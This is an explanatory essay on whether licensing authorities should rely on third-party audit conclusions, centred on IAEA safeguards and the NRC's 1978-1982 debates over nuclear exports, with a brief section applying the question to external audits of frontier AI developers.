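# Relying on third-party audits when licensing sensitive technology

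## Licences, audits and what it means to rely on one

Governments require permission to export or release certain technologies, usually because the same item can be used for ordinary or very destructive purposes. The licensing authority is the public body that grants, refuses, conditions or withdraws that permission. It can seldom inspect a foreign reactor or a software company itself, so it relies on the findings of an international inspectorate or a private auditor. How far it should rely on them became a matter of dispute in the United States after Congress tightened the rules on nuclear exports in 1978, and advanced AI has raised the question again.

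### Three parties

An American company that wants to ship reactor fuel abroad applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses such exports. *Export licensing criteria*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), lists the tests that the NRC must apply. One is that the fuel will come under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states are turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Others are that nobody will use the fuel in a nuclear explosive, that its physical security will be adequate, and that the export is "not inimical to the common defense and security".

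That last test, the non-inimicality finding, is a judgement about American security that IAEA inspectors cannot make for the NRC. The safeguards test requires only that an audit, in the form of IAEA safeguards, will be in place. The rules define adequate physical security but not adequate safeguards, which leaves open whether the NRC should also ask how well the safeguards work.

The importing state gives the auditor declarations, records and access to its plants. The auditor then reports a conclusion, which the licensing authority reads, but most of the evidence stays with the auditor. The IAEA reports its conclusions to its own Board of Governors. The IAEA (2013) listed among its working principles strict protection of the information it acquires and conclusions based on its secretariat's own findings. The NRC therefore decides on an exporter's application partly on the basis of an auditor's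 conclusion about the importing state. With AI, the developer would be both the applicant and the audited party, so an unfavourable audit would directly harm its own business.

A third-party audit is an examination by someone who is neither the party examined nor the authority that decides on the licence. The audit conclusion is the auditor's stated finding, not the evidence behind it. An authority relies on the conclusion when it treats that finding as a reason for a licensing decision without repeating the audit.

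### What an audit can report, and how much weight to give it

Power stations keep their used fuel in ponds of water, and the fuel contains plutonium. An auditor who looks into the guarding of such a pond might report any of four things:

1. A procedure exists: the operator has agreed to a camera over the pond.
2. People followed it: the camera ran, and an inspector went through the pictures on schedule.
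3. It works: if somebody had lifted fuel out, the pictures would have shown it.
4. No violation occurred: all the fuel is still there, or went where the records say.

People can easily slip from one item on this list to the next without noticing. A camera can work perfectly but point at the wrong corner. The fuel can also stay in place under a broken camera if nobody tries to take it. A long record without a detected theft is therefore consistent with either a good camera that deterred thieves or a bad one that missed them.

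Financial auditors have a settled vocabulary for their opinions, and it carries over well to audits of sensitive technology. An unqualified opinion means that the auditor found the accounts fair in every respect that matters. A qualified opinion means that the auditor found them fair except for a named matter. An adverse opinion means that the auditor found errors so serious and widespread that nobody should trust the accounts as a whole. A disclaimer means that the auditor had too little evidence to give an opinion. It contains no finding either way, though people tend to hear it as a mild accusation.

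The licensing authority still has to decide how much the audit's conclusion counts. Reliance is decisive if the authority licenses on a clean conclusion, refuses without one, and looks no further. It is presumptive if the authority licenses on a clean conclusion unless somebody produces good evidence against it, which puts the burden on the doubter. The authority may instead weigh the conclusion alongside intelligence reports, the recipient's history and its politics. Or officials may read the conclusion only as background, and would have reached the same decision without it.

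In a booklet for general readers, the inspectorate itself described the information from its safeguards as "only one, although an important one, of several sources" open to governments (IAEA 1983). It thought its own Board could rely on the safeguards more heavily, and was entitled to presume that no serious problem existed as long as the Director General had reported nothing.

### How IAEA safeguards work

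Exporting countries used to carry out inspections themselves. In the 1950s, a state that sold nuclear equipment wrote a right of inspection into the sales agreement and sent its own officials. The IAEA was founded in 1957. By its own account, it made its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway, and took over the exporters' role from then on. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, then linked audits to export licences. States without nuclear weapons that join the treaty must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, and every member undertakes not to export nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover it.

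The state first declares to the IAEA what nuclear plants it has, how they are laid out, and how much material of each kind they hold. It then sends regular accounting reports. Inspectors compare the declarations with what they find.

Nuclear inspectors need to know how large a discrepancy matters and how soon they have to notice it. The size that matters is called the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material for which they cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of the isotope U-235. These figures are larger than the critical mass, the minimum for a chain reaction, because they allow for material lost in manufacture.

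How soon inspectors must detect a diversion of nuclear material depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts. In 1983 the IAEA estimated that this would take seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months for plutonium still in used fuel, and about a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. Detection counts as timely if it comes within a period of about the same order of magnitude, so inspectors must check stored plutonium far more often than natural uranium.

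Most detection relies on material accounting. The operator keeps a ledger of what comes in and goes out, and inspectors check it against a physical inventory. At a reactor, they can count the fuel assemblies (the bundles of rods that go into the core) to see immediately whether one is missing. Counting would not reveal a dummy assembly, so they also measure a random sample. The IAEA aimed for samples large enough to give a 90 to 95% chance of detection.

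Suppose a pond holds 200 assemblies, each with half a significant quantity of plutonium. A state that wanted one significant quantity would have to take two assemblies and leave dummies in their place. If the inspector measures *n* assemblies, the chance of missing both dummies is (200 − *n*)(199 − *n*) ÷ (200 × 199). To bring that below 10%, the inspector has to measure 137 of the 200. Plants that process powders and liquids are harder to inspect because measurement error alone can exceed a significant quantity.

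Inspectors cannot watch a used-fuel pond all year, so seals on containers and cameras over the water cover the time between visits. This means inspectors need not repeat on each visit what they verified on the last. The film cameras of the early 1980s took pictures at short intervals, and inspectors reviewed the film every two to three months, in time to detect the removal of used fuel. In 1982 the IAEA carried out almost 1,700 inspections at about 500 facilities. Inspectors found numerous anomalies each year, mostly minor ones such as printing errors and failed instruments, and the IAEA reported that it had resolved every one.

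The agreements a state has signed determine what inspectors may look at. A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, including material the state should have declared but did not. States without nuclear weapons conclude one when they join the NPT.

The Additional Protocol is a further agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access to more places, so that it can look for activities a state has not declared. The IAEA adopted the model text in 1997, after undeclared material and activities were found in some states that already had comprehensive safeguards agreements, according to its safeguards glossary.

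The broader conclusion is the finding that all nuclear material in a state, not just the declared part, remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA draws it only for states with both agreements in force, and first did so in 1999.

### What the IAEA's conclusions assert

The IAEA secretariat reports a conclusion for each state once a year. Its *Drawing safeguards conclusions* sets out how the wording depends on the state's agreements.

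| Agreements in force | What the secretariat must have found | What it can then conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, all evaluations complete | No indication of diversion, of undeclared production at declared sites, or of undeclared material or activities | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation for undeclared activity still open | No indication of diversion or of undeclared production at declared sites | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
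| Comprehensive agreement only | The same | The same |
| Agreement for particular items only | No indication of diversion or misuse of those items | Those items remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offer by a nuclear-weapon state | No indication of undeclared withdrawal from safeguards | Material in the selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreement allows |
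| None | – | Nothing |

In every row, the secretariat infers "it remained in peaceful activities" from "we found no indication". That inference is only as reliable as the search, so the IAEA draws a conclusion only after it has carried out enough safeguards activity in the state, evaluated all the relevant information it holds, and addressed the anomalies that came up. Even then, it claims to offer "credible assurances" and concedes that absolute assurance is impossible.

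Most states do not receive the broader conclusion, which is the strongest the IAEA draws. According to an EU statement to the Board (2026), the IAEA drew it for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating 63 others that had both agreements in force. An exporter who reads only that a country's declared material stayed in peaceful use has learned nothing about whether the country has a hidden plant.

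The conclusions are also limited to a year that has ended, whereas a licensing authority wants to know what will happen to a reactor over the decades of its life. The IAEA said in 1983 that it had neither the authority nor the means to evaluate a state's future nuclear intentions. A state can also leave the NPT on three months' notice. If inspectors find a diversion, they cannot stop it. The Board can report the state to the UN Security Council and suspend assistance, but other governments have to impose the most damaging penalties.

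Sometimes the IAEA cannot reach a conclusion. According to the agency, this usually happens because a state keeps refusing inspectors, restricts their access or their equipment, fails to report material, or cannot explain a gap in its accounts. The Director General must then tell the Board promptly. By 1983 that had happened twice, and both cases were later resolved.

Iran is the major current case. Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again from February 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) gives the Director General's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, about ten significant quantities, when the June 2025 attacks began. He could give no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium. In November he wrote that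 the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026).

An accountant would call this a disclaimer, and it does not mean that inspectors caught Iran diverting anything. The Board made a separate adverse finding in June 2025, the day before the first attacks, when it found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026).

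The IAEA may be unable to draw a conclusion about a state for reasons that are not the state's fault. It could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine for 2025 because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from some declared material. The EU noted that the IAEA had found nothing there to suggest a proliferation concern. An authority that granted licences only where the IAEA had drawn the broader conclusion would refuse both Ukraine and Iran. It would also refuse a number of states that have hardly any nuclear material and still have an old form of the small quantities protocol, which suspends most safeguards duties. The old form suspends both the state's duty to submit an initial report and the IAEA's right to inspect, so the IAEA has stopped drawing conclusions about these states.

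### Frontier AI models

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at performance no more than a year behind the state of the art. The argument for requiring permission before release is similar to the one for reactors. A model that helps programmers may also help people mount cyberattacks, it may behave in ways its developer never intended, and once a developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall the copies. Much of what an authority would want to know is confidential and takes expertise to interpret, so it would again depend on an auditor, as some laws and release decisions already do. Brundage and colleagues want auditors with deep access to non-public information to verify a company's claims and evaluate its practices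 against relevant standards. An inspector can weigh plutonium and seal the container, but AI developers keep changing their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

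## The case for accepting the inspectorate's conclusion

The most deferential position is that a licensing authority should accept the inspectorate's conclusion without judging for itself how well the inspectors work. NRC commissioner Richard Kennedy came close to this position in a letter to Senator Church on 26 January 1978, when the Senate was considering the bill that became the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. Kennedy had joined the NRC from the White House, where he directed planning for the National Security Council, according to the introduction printed with his talk *Safeguards*.

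Kennedy wanted Congress to instruct the NRC to accept, without question, the executive branch's assessments of international safeguards. His fellow commissioner Victor Gilinsky described the request this way four days later, in a letter to Senator John Glenn now in the public files of the NRC (1978). Gilinsky opposed the idea, so "without question" may be harsher than anything Kennedy wrote. But Gilinsky also quoted Kennedy's own words when he wrote that Kennedy did not want the NRC to look behind "safeguards regimes which we have agreed by treaty should be applied".

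Under the proposal, the NRC would have relied on the State Department, which relied on the IAEA. But according to Gilinsky, the executive branch had told the NRC not to read its recommendation of a licence as approval of how safeguards were working in any particular country. If so, the assessment that Kennedy wanted the NRC to accept may not have existed.

Congress let the NRC keep its own review. Twelve days after Kennedy's letter, the Senate voted 56 to 36 to set aside an amendment that would have limited the commission to reviewing a licence once every five years (Voteview, *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 665*). The vote concerned the frequency of reviews and did not settle what the NRC should examine. State Department officials kept arguing for a narrow review, most fully at a closed meeting in July 1979 (NRC, *Briefing by Executive Branch on International Safeguards*, 1979).

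### "Will be applied"

Congress wrote that IAEA safeguards "will be applied" to an export but that physical security must be "adequate", and it told the NRC to define adequacy in regulations. Thomas Pickering, the assistant secretary of state who led the briefing, argued that when Congress wanted a judgement of quality, it used the word "adequate" and provided a standard, and that it did neither for safeguards. His deputy, Louis Nosenzo, thought the bill's history left no ambiguity about this.

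On their reading, the safeguards criterion requires only that a safeguards agreement exist and that the IAEA be carrying out inspections under it. The quality of those inspections belongs in the non-inimicality finding, where the NRC can weigh it against everything else it knows about the country. Pickering expected quality to matter there only in special cases.

GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) explains that the NRC must find the specific criteria met before it can issue a licence. If effectiveness were part of the safeguards criterion, weak inspections could therefore block an export to a close ally. If the NRC considered effectiveness under the non-inimicality finding instead, the ally's good record could outweigh the weak inspections.

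Gilinsky complained that this reduced the criterion to a formality. Nosenzo called that a mischaracterisation, and the State Department checked more than the agreement. It asked whether the IAEA had a facility attachment, which sets out inspection procedures for a particular plant, and if not, it got the agency's assurance that inspections would go ahead anyway.

Earlier in the meeting, Gilinsky had asked whether the NRC could fairly ask if the IAEA was meeting its own standards, and Pickering said he believed it could. When Gilinsky raised the point again soon afterwards, Pickering said no, the test was whether the IAEA was implementing safeguards as it generally did around the world. I doubt either answer was careless. Once the criterion requires inspections to take place, somebody has to decide the minimum number and quality of inspections that will satisfy it.

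Commissioner Peter Bradford had called the State Department's reading "just plain wrong" three weeks earlier, in the NRC's *Discussion of International Safeguards Matters* (1979). The Act itself, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-242* (1978), gives him some support, since its listed purposes include "ensuring effective controls by the United States" over nuclear exports. Chairman Joseph Hendrie was more sympathetic to the State Department, because nothing in the criterion requires the safeguards to be "good, bad or indifferent". Kennedy thought a respectable legal opinion could support the reading, but was not sure he would take that position himself.

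The argument is fairly sound as an interpretation of one criterion, but it does not lead to Kennedy's conclusion. The NRC must still make the non-inimicality finding, and Pickering agreed that adequacy was relevant to that finding.

### Fuel for a Swiss reactor

The executive branch had already applied this reading to an export to Switzerland. Nosenzo (1978), in *Export License Application Analysis*, recommended a licence for about 11,600 kg of low-enriched uranium, which a West German plant would make into fuel for Beznau II, a Swiss power reactor.

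Switzerland had ratified the NPT in 1977 but had not yet concluded the safeguards agreement the treaty requires. However, an agreement between Switzerland, the United States and the IAEA, in force since 1972, already put American fuel under safeguards, so the executive branch considered the safeguards criterion met.

Officials did more work to assess physical security. They compared Swiss and West German protection with the IAEA's published recommendations, collected assurances from both governments, and judged the plants and shipments adequately guarded. They made no similar comparison for the inspections.

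Nosenzo's analysis discusses the quality of IAEA safeguards only near the end, under "Additional Factors". The IAEA had reported that it detected no diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material in any of the 45 states where it had carried out inspections, but it also reported some deficiencies in its system. These were acknowledged deficiencies, meaning weaknesses that the auditor, the audited party or the authority has admitted. Nosenzo agreed that they needed correcting but had "no reason to believe that the IAEA Secretariat's report is not valid". He concluded that the commitments, assurances and safeguards together were adequate for this export. His analysis includes no inspection results from Switzerland.

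Switzerland was an easy case, partly because turning low-enriched uranium into bomb parts takes a long time. But the reasoning on the safeguards criterion would have been the same for any country with an agreement in force and inspectors at work, even one that kept poor records.

### What the United States had agreed to

Kennedy's phrase about regimes "agreed by treaty" points to a bargain in which the United States had handed the inspection of its exports to the IAEA. Pickering described this as a conscious policy decision with known disadvantages, mainly that Washington no longer had complete control. In exchange, it had a system that covered far more countries and in which Americans served as board members and inspectors. He argued that, having made that choice, the United States should presume the system was working at least adequately, particularly where a country's credentials were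 good.

This is a presumption of adequacy, the default assumption that safeguards work because they are in place. It is more modest than the position Gilinsky attributed to Kennedy because contrary evidence can defeat it.

The treaties count against any stronger claim. At the same briefing, Nosenzo said that American agreements with importing countries generally gave the United States a fallback right to apply its own safeguards if it believed the IAEA's were not effective. Bradford noted in a letter from the NRC that a new agreement with Australia lacked the automatic right found in earlier agreements. A government can hardly use such a right without some idea of how effective the inspections are, so the negotiators must have expected somebody in Washington to keep assessing them.

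### Evaluating the evaluator

The State Department's main worry was that if American officials started to evaluate the IAEA, safeguards would become bilateral again, with each supplier checking its own customers. William Dircks, from the NRC's safeguards office, described this worry to the commissioners at their June meeting. He said the department did not want to give the impression that the United States was seeking to do its own inspections and "evaluate the IAEA itself".

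Dircks thought that this was partly a smokescreen, and Gilinsky called it a straw man. Kennedy took it more seriously and made the department's case for it. He said the IAEA's system was clearly not the best imaginable, but it was the only one available unless the United States wanted to go back to bilateral inspection. That might work for countries that had dealings with the United States but would do nothing about the others. The sensible course was therefore to strengthen the IAEA, which public condemnation was unlikely to do.

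Inspection depends on the consent of the countries being inspected. Pickering told the commissioners in July that many countries disliked having anyone verify their word and would freely accept only a limited burden. If they came to see IAEA inspectors as collecting evidence for American licensing decisions, they might cooperate less. That would make the inspectorate less effective, even if the United States knew more about it.

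Officials who took this view wanted to address the deficiencies through the IAEA in Vienna rather than through individual licensing decisions. In *Draft Action Plan to Strengthen IAEA Safeguards*, Shea and Smith (1978) sent the commissioners a plan whose first draft was based mainly on the NRC's contributions. Nosenzo said that American pressure had helped to produce the IAEA's annual critical report on its own safeguards, and that the United States was now pushing for a task force to correct the problems the report identified. He wanted inspections good enough that the United States could take the IAEA's statement of no significant diversion at "face value, and believe it".

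That is an odd goal for somebody with no reason to doubt the statement, and progress towards it was slow. By 1981 the GAO had found that the American effort had produced some positive results, but had less effect on safeguards in the field than officials had hoped. Meanwhile, exporters were applying for licences.

Gilinsky answered the fear of undermining the IAEA by saying that two agencies of one government can exchange information in confidence. This seems right as far as it goes, because the risk to cooperation is a much better argument against publishing a ranking of countries than against privately asking the State Department what it knows. But Kennedy noted that the NRC's licensing procedures might give outside parties access to information that the State Department could keep to itself, and that knowing information exists sometimes matters more than its contents.

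### Confidential data and equal treatment

Pickering insisted that the NRC already received all the information available to the executive branch, but even a willing State Department could not share what it didn't have, and detailed results for individual countries mostly stayed with the IAEA. Gilinsky had reported in 1978 that the department could not supply even a classified list of countries with deficient safeguards, because the IAEA's rules kept the department from receiving it.

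Pickering defended those rules with an American example. The United States was offering to put some of its own nuclear plants under IAEA safeguards, and he had just had to explain to Senator Glenn how the agency would protect American firms' commercial secrets. He said confidentiality "has to cut both ways", so the United States could not demand secrecy for its own companies and disclosure from everyone else's.

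This convincingly explains why the NRC had so little evidence. But a lack of evidence, whatever the reason for it, doesn't show that the safeguards work. Both sides also thought the IAEA kept some things secret for no good reason, and the State Department was pressing the agency to release more.

Another reason officials had not to ask about particular countries was that the IAEA applies a common set of safeguards to similar plants wherever they are. Pickering therefore thought that the agency's general report was a better guide to how inspectors would cover an export than a record of past practice in one country. His colleague Boright gave the example of fuel fabrication plants. He argued that if the report shows that inspectors struggle at these plants because the measuring technology is not good enough, the NRC knows what it needs to know about any such plant, whichever country it is in.

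Anonymous reporting works for problems that come from the technology, but not for bad record-keeping. Boright acknowledged that national accounting systems were perhaps specific to each country, and Gilinsky had pointed to countries whose systems could not be audited because they kept no systematic records. An exporter cannot learn from an anonymous report whether its customer is one of them.

Bradford asked about a harder case, a fuel plant with serious trouble accounting for its material. The trouble might appear in the IAEA's report without a name attached and be missing from the State Department's assessment of the country. Nosenzo replied that the department would tell the NRC it had no reason to believe anyone had diverted material. He thought that would be accurate and that a large quantity of material unaccounted for was "another issue", but for a licensing authority the two are surely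 the same issue.

### If the answer is no

Part of the resistance to an NRC judgement was about who should make it. According to the GAO, critics had questioned since 1975 whether a regulator outside the president's control should have such a visible role in what were essentially foreign-policy decisions. The GAO did not find enough reason to remove the NRC from that role. If the commission refused, the president and Congress could become directly involved, so the NRC did not necessarily make the final decision.

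Hendrie raised a more practical difficulty in July. Gilinsky, who had been discussing highly enriched uranium, read the IAEA's rules as calling for inspectors to check stocks of it four times a year, and the agency's own report showed that they did so far less often. Boright objected that the figures were the secretariat's goals and that the IAEA's Board had never adopted them as requirements. Gilinsky thought the frequency inadequate even if inspectors achieved it.

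Hendrie asked Gilinsky what he proposed to do about the export in front of him. If the inspections fell short of the IAEA's goals, and those goals were too low, should the United States shut down its nuclear export business? Gilinsky answered that each commissioner would have to decide, and that going too far in one direction would undermine the IAEA, while going too far in the other would undermine the Act.

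Hendrie's question is the hardest to answer of those raised in favor of deference. If an authority will grant the license whatever it finds, it gains little from judging the inspectorate. If it refuses whenever it finds a weakness, it may have nobody left to supply. This argument is less persuasive if the authority has options between the two, which the NRC's 1982 policy tried to provide. Pickering had already conceded to Bradford that if the same deficiency kept appearing in the IAEA's reports and nothing improved, it would eventually become a question for the non-inimicality finding.

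## The case for judging the safeguards independently

Victor Gilinsky, the commissioner who objected to Kennedy's proposal in 1978, thought the United States gained very little from inspections if it never examined how good they were. In 1982 Peter Bradford defended the narrower view that the NRC could presume inspections worked, but only until it learned of serious failings. By then the commission as a whole had told Congress it was worried about the inspections, and Kennedy himself had agreed that the critics had a point.

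### Inspections and promises

A country that buys American reactor fuel promises not to make explosives from it, and inspections should give the seller further reason to believe that promise. In a letter to Senator Glenn, held in the NRC files, Gilinsky argued that inspections of unknown quality give no such reason and leave exports protected by "little more than a simple reliance on promises by recipients". He allowed that American intelligence might detect a violation, but thought this was still far less protection than Congress believed it was getting when it first insisted on international inspection.

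Inspections can deter a buyer even if the seller knows nothing about them. Finley noted in *The Implementation of International Nuclear Safeguards* (1981), the GAO's testimony to the Senate, that the mere presence of inspectors might inhibit a government considering a diversion. But the buyer usually knows how good the inspections are, because it sees where the cameras point, how often inspectors come, and which of its records they cannot follow. Deterrence is therefore likely to be weakest where the inspections are worst, and a seller will not know where that is unless it asks how good the inspections are.

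Gilinsky also thought that Kennedy's argument ruled out too much. If agreeing to IAEA inspection meant that the NRC should not assess the inspections itself, then the State Department should not assess them either, and nobody in the American government could ask whether they met American requirements.

The State Department had some information, but Gilinsky described it as informal, ad hoc and intuitive. Officials blended it into an overall recommendation, in which foreign policy could outweigh a suspicion that the safeguards were inadequate. A commissioner who read "we recommend a licence" could not tell whether the officials thought the inspections were good, or thought they were poor but the customer was important. Gilinsky wanted the NRC to judge the safeguards separately from foreign policy. Whatever else went into decisions about exports, he wrote, "the one fixed point must be their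 protection against diversion to military uses".

### The countries that the IAEA did not name

His main example was the countries whose records were too unsystematic for inspectors to audit. The IAEA had recently described these countries, without naming them, in its Special Safeguards Implementation Report, a critical account of its own work.

If a country does not keep a proper ledger, inspectors can count what they find in the store but cannot know how much should be there. They can visit for years without finding a discrepancy.

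The State Department could not get the names either, so the NRC would have to "trust to luck" that its next customer was not among them. Suppose five of the 45 countries under inspection had unusable records. A licensing officer who knew nothing else would estimate a one-in-nine chance that a given applicant was one of them. Because that chance is the same for all 45, the officer would have no reason to treat one applicant differently from another, and could only refuse everybody or, presumably, supply everybody. In practice officials knew a good deal about most customers, but the IAEA's report added nothing to what they knew about any particular one.

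Gilinsky did not blame the inspectors for this. He thought their report was straightforward and a healthy sign, and that they wanted the agency's main members to help get stricter safeguards accepted. He also rejected the idea that the NRC lacked the competence to assess inspections. Its safeguards office had enough expert staff, but nobody could give them anything to assess.

### The warning of November 1981

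Nunzio Palladino, the new chairman of the NRC, wrote to Congress in August 1981 that he and commissioner John Ahearne supported a GAO recommendation that Congress say how far the NRC should consider the effectiveness of safeguards when licensing exports (Palladino, 1981). Congress had not answered when the commission sent its own assessment of the safeguards to Clement Zablocki, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, on 27 November.

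The Associated Press quoted the commission's concern that "the IAEA safeguards system would not detect a diversion" of nuclear materials. The commission had been issuing licences on the basis that IAEA safeguards would cover the exports, and it now doubted that the safeguards would serve their main purpose. It told Zablocki that it was reviewing what this meant for its own licensing duties.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing five days later. Kennedy appeared for the State Department, where he was now an under secretary and the American ambassador to the IAEA. A study prepared for the NRC had concluded that, with current techniques, the IAEA's goal of detecting military use of nuclear fuel was "not generally attainable". Kennedy agreed, according to *Diversion of nuclear fuel for arms may go undetected, U.S. admits* (Ruby, 1981). He still thought the remedy was to support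 the IAEA and help it overcome its weaknesses, including a shortage of staff. But it had become much harder to argue that the NRC should rely on the State Department's satisfaction with the safeguards instead of assessing them itself.

Finley gave the committee the GAO's explanation of the problems. The number of inspectors had not kept up with the number and size of the plants, a substantial amount of material was in a form that nobody could yet measure, and some countries kept poor accounts. Governments have a right to reject individual inspectors, but a growing number were rejecting whole categories of them on political, linguistic or nationalistic grounds. Other governments retaliated, so the IAEA could not send its inspectors where they would be most useful. The GAO had reported the same basic problems in 1975.

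Two former IAEA inspectors also testified. The problems witnesses described included a lack of trained technicians, tight restrictions on where and when inspectors could travel, and an "extreme reluctance" at the top of the agency to find anything wrong. Former inspectors have inside knowledge, but they may also have left with a grievance. The IAEA had already disputed testimony that one former inspector, Roger Richter, gave that June, and its comments appear in the printed record of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981). But the December witnesses' account is more credible because much of it agreed with the study that Kennedy had partly endorsed.

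Senator Gary Hart called at the hearing for the United States to suspend its nuclear exports until it was confident in the safeguards. He had chaired the Senate's subcommittee on nuclear regulation, but he told a House hearing the following March that he had only recently learned of the shortcomings, from the NRC's November letter and a former inspector's testimony. Kamerer (1982), in *House Foreign Affairs Hearing on IAEA Safeguards*, recorded the exchange for the commissioners. Hart's account supports Gilinsky's position better than anything in Gilinsky's own letter. Officials had known about the shortcomings for years, but it took an agency with its own duty to assess exports to bring them to the attention of a senator who specialised in the subject.

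### The exports that Bradford would have refused

On 18 March 1982, the commission wrote to Zablocki that the majority had decided to keep its existing procedures, with closer scrutiny of the exports that worried it. Bradford disagreed, and the letter included his view (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1982).

Bradford read the safeguards criterion as requiring the NRC to consider adequacy. The commission could normally presume that inspections in the importing country were adequate, without having to prove it. But it could not find the criterion met if it knew that the safeguards were likely to be ineffectual. Bradford thought the shortcomings in the November letter were serious enough to undermine the presumption for two classes of export.

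The first class was all exports to heavy-water reactors that refuel while running. Most power reactors shut down to refuel, typically about once a year, and inspectors can then count the fuel assemblies in the open core and seal it until the next shutdown. A heavy-water reactor of the common Canadian design holds thousands of small fuel bundles in horizontal tubes, and machines replace used bundles with fresh ones while the reactor is producing power. Inspectors can't count the fuel in an open core, so they must track the bundles continually, mostly with cameras and seals. Finley had testified that such surveillance systems were not reliable. The operator can also remove fuel early, when its plutonium is better suited to weapons, without a shutdown that would attract attention.

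Pakistan had a reactor of this kind at Karachi. These reactors run on natural uranium, so a country that has uranium and a plant to make fuel bundles does not need to import fuel. According to Ruby, IAEA officials had recently sent their Board an unusual warning that they might soon be unable to account for all of Pakistan's nuclear material, because the country could now make its own reactor fuel. If inspectors do not know how many bundles went into the reactor, they learn much less from counting the used ones in the pond. Kennedy told the senators that the IAEA could detect a diversion in Pakistan only with new cameras and more frequent visits.

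Bradford's second class was all exports that would lead to separated plutonium, if the United States was going to let that plutonium enter or remain in a country without nuclear weapons. The plutonium in used fuel is mixed with intensely radioactive waste until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium, which a state can then use in a weapon.

Plants that handle material in bulk take more inspection effort than reactors, according to the IAEA, and at a reprocessing plant even the amount of plutonium arriving is uncertain. The operator calculates the plutonium in a fuel assembly from the fuel's history in the reactor rather than weighing it. Ruby reported that the IAEA was responsible for 86 tons of plutonium and had only a rough estimate for 52 of them, enough for about 6,000 bombs. A rough estimate is tolerable if the plutonium is inside assemblies that inspectors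 can count. But once a plant dissolves the assemblies and measures less plutonium than the operator calculated, the difference could be theft or an error in the calculation.

The IAEA also had little experience safeguarding reprocessing plants. As Finley explained, there were few such plants, and most were in nuclear-armed countries, which the NPT did not oblige to accept safeguards.

Even with perfect measurement and prompt detection, inspectors might discover a loss too late for other governments to act, because a state that has done the preparatory work needs only days to make bomb parts from separated plutonium. The whole commission accepted this point. In a later letter to Zablocki, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1982) recalled telling Congress on 2 March that it could not count on inspection alone for timely warning in such a case. Bradford's argument is stronger for separated plutonium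 than for heavy-water reactors, where more cameras and visits might be enough.

His second class also depended on what the United States would allow, since many of its agreements required American consent before a customer could reprocess American fuel. The executive branch later gave some trading partners long-term consent in advance. Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard*, argues that between 1978 and 1996 the executive branch systematically dismantled the legal limits on such approvals and left the United States with little control over what happened to the used fuel. If Greenberg is right, it became more important to ask about plutonium when licensing the original export, because there might be no real decision later.

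Bradford's reading of the law is open to challenge. The criterion requires that safeguards "will be applied", and inspections that are unlikely to catch anything arguably meet it. He could reply that safeguards have a defined purpose, the timely detection of a missing significant quantity, and that a procedure with no reasonable prospect of achieving this does not count as one. That reply works well for separated plutonium, but it is less convincing for a plant where inspectors would probably notice a diversion a few months late.

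### Judging without the inspection data

An obvious objection to Gilinsky's proposal is that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) knew less about the inspections than the people who carried them out. Gilinsky himself wrote in his letter that no government agency was in a position to assess safeguards for export licences. In 1982 the NRC told Zablocki that it still rarely had much specific information from the IAEA about a particular country or plant, and that what it had was mostly general. Felton (1982), who handled a request for documents from the NRC's files, listed among them an executive summary of the IAEA's safeguards report for 1981.

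The commission could not have repeated the audit with this information, but it did not need to know more than the inspectors to use what they had admitted. If the inspectorate reports that it cannot meet its own goals at a certain type of plant, a licensing authority can take that seriously without seeing the inspection files.

Bradford's two classes rely on this kind of knowledge. He would have refused exports based on the type of plant and material, so he did not need the names that Gilinsky could not get. State Department officials had argued that the IAEA's general report gave the NRC enough information about each type of plant. Bradford could accept that argument and conclude that the NRC knew enough to refuse the exports.

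The drawback of Bradford's rule is that it doesn't account for differences between customers. Canada generates its nuclear power in heavy-water reactors that refuel while running. On Bradford's reading, an export for one of them would have failed the safeguards criterion just as an export to Pakistan would, even though nobody in Washington was worried that Canada would build a bomb. Gilinsky's approach would distinguish between the two countries, but it requires information that the NRC did not have.

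An outside authority may also be better placed than the inspectorate to say that the results are poor. Gilinsky told the senators that member states constrained the inspections and that the IAEA's senior officials tended to be "overly cautious" about important issues. An inspectorate that needs each government's cooperation for its next visit has reasons to describe a problem mildly. The NRC did not depend on those governments, and it could combine the audit with intelligence that the IAEA did not have. After the commission reached its conclusion about timely warning, the director of central intelligence asked his deputies to review how well American intelligence covered the same activities, though he considered the conclusion "not a new discovery" (CIA, *Global Nuclear Inspections*, 1982).

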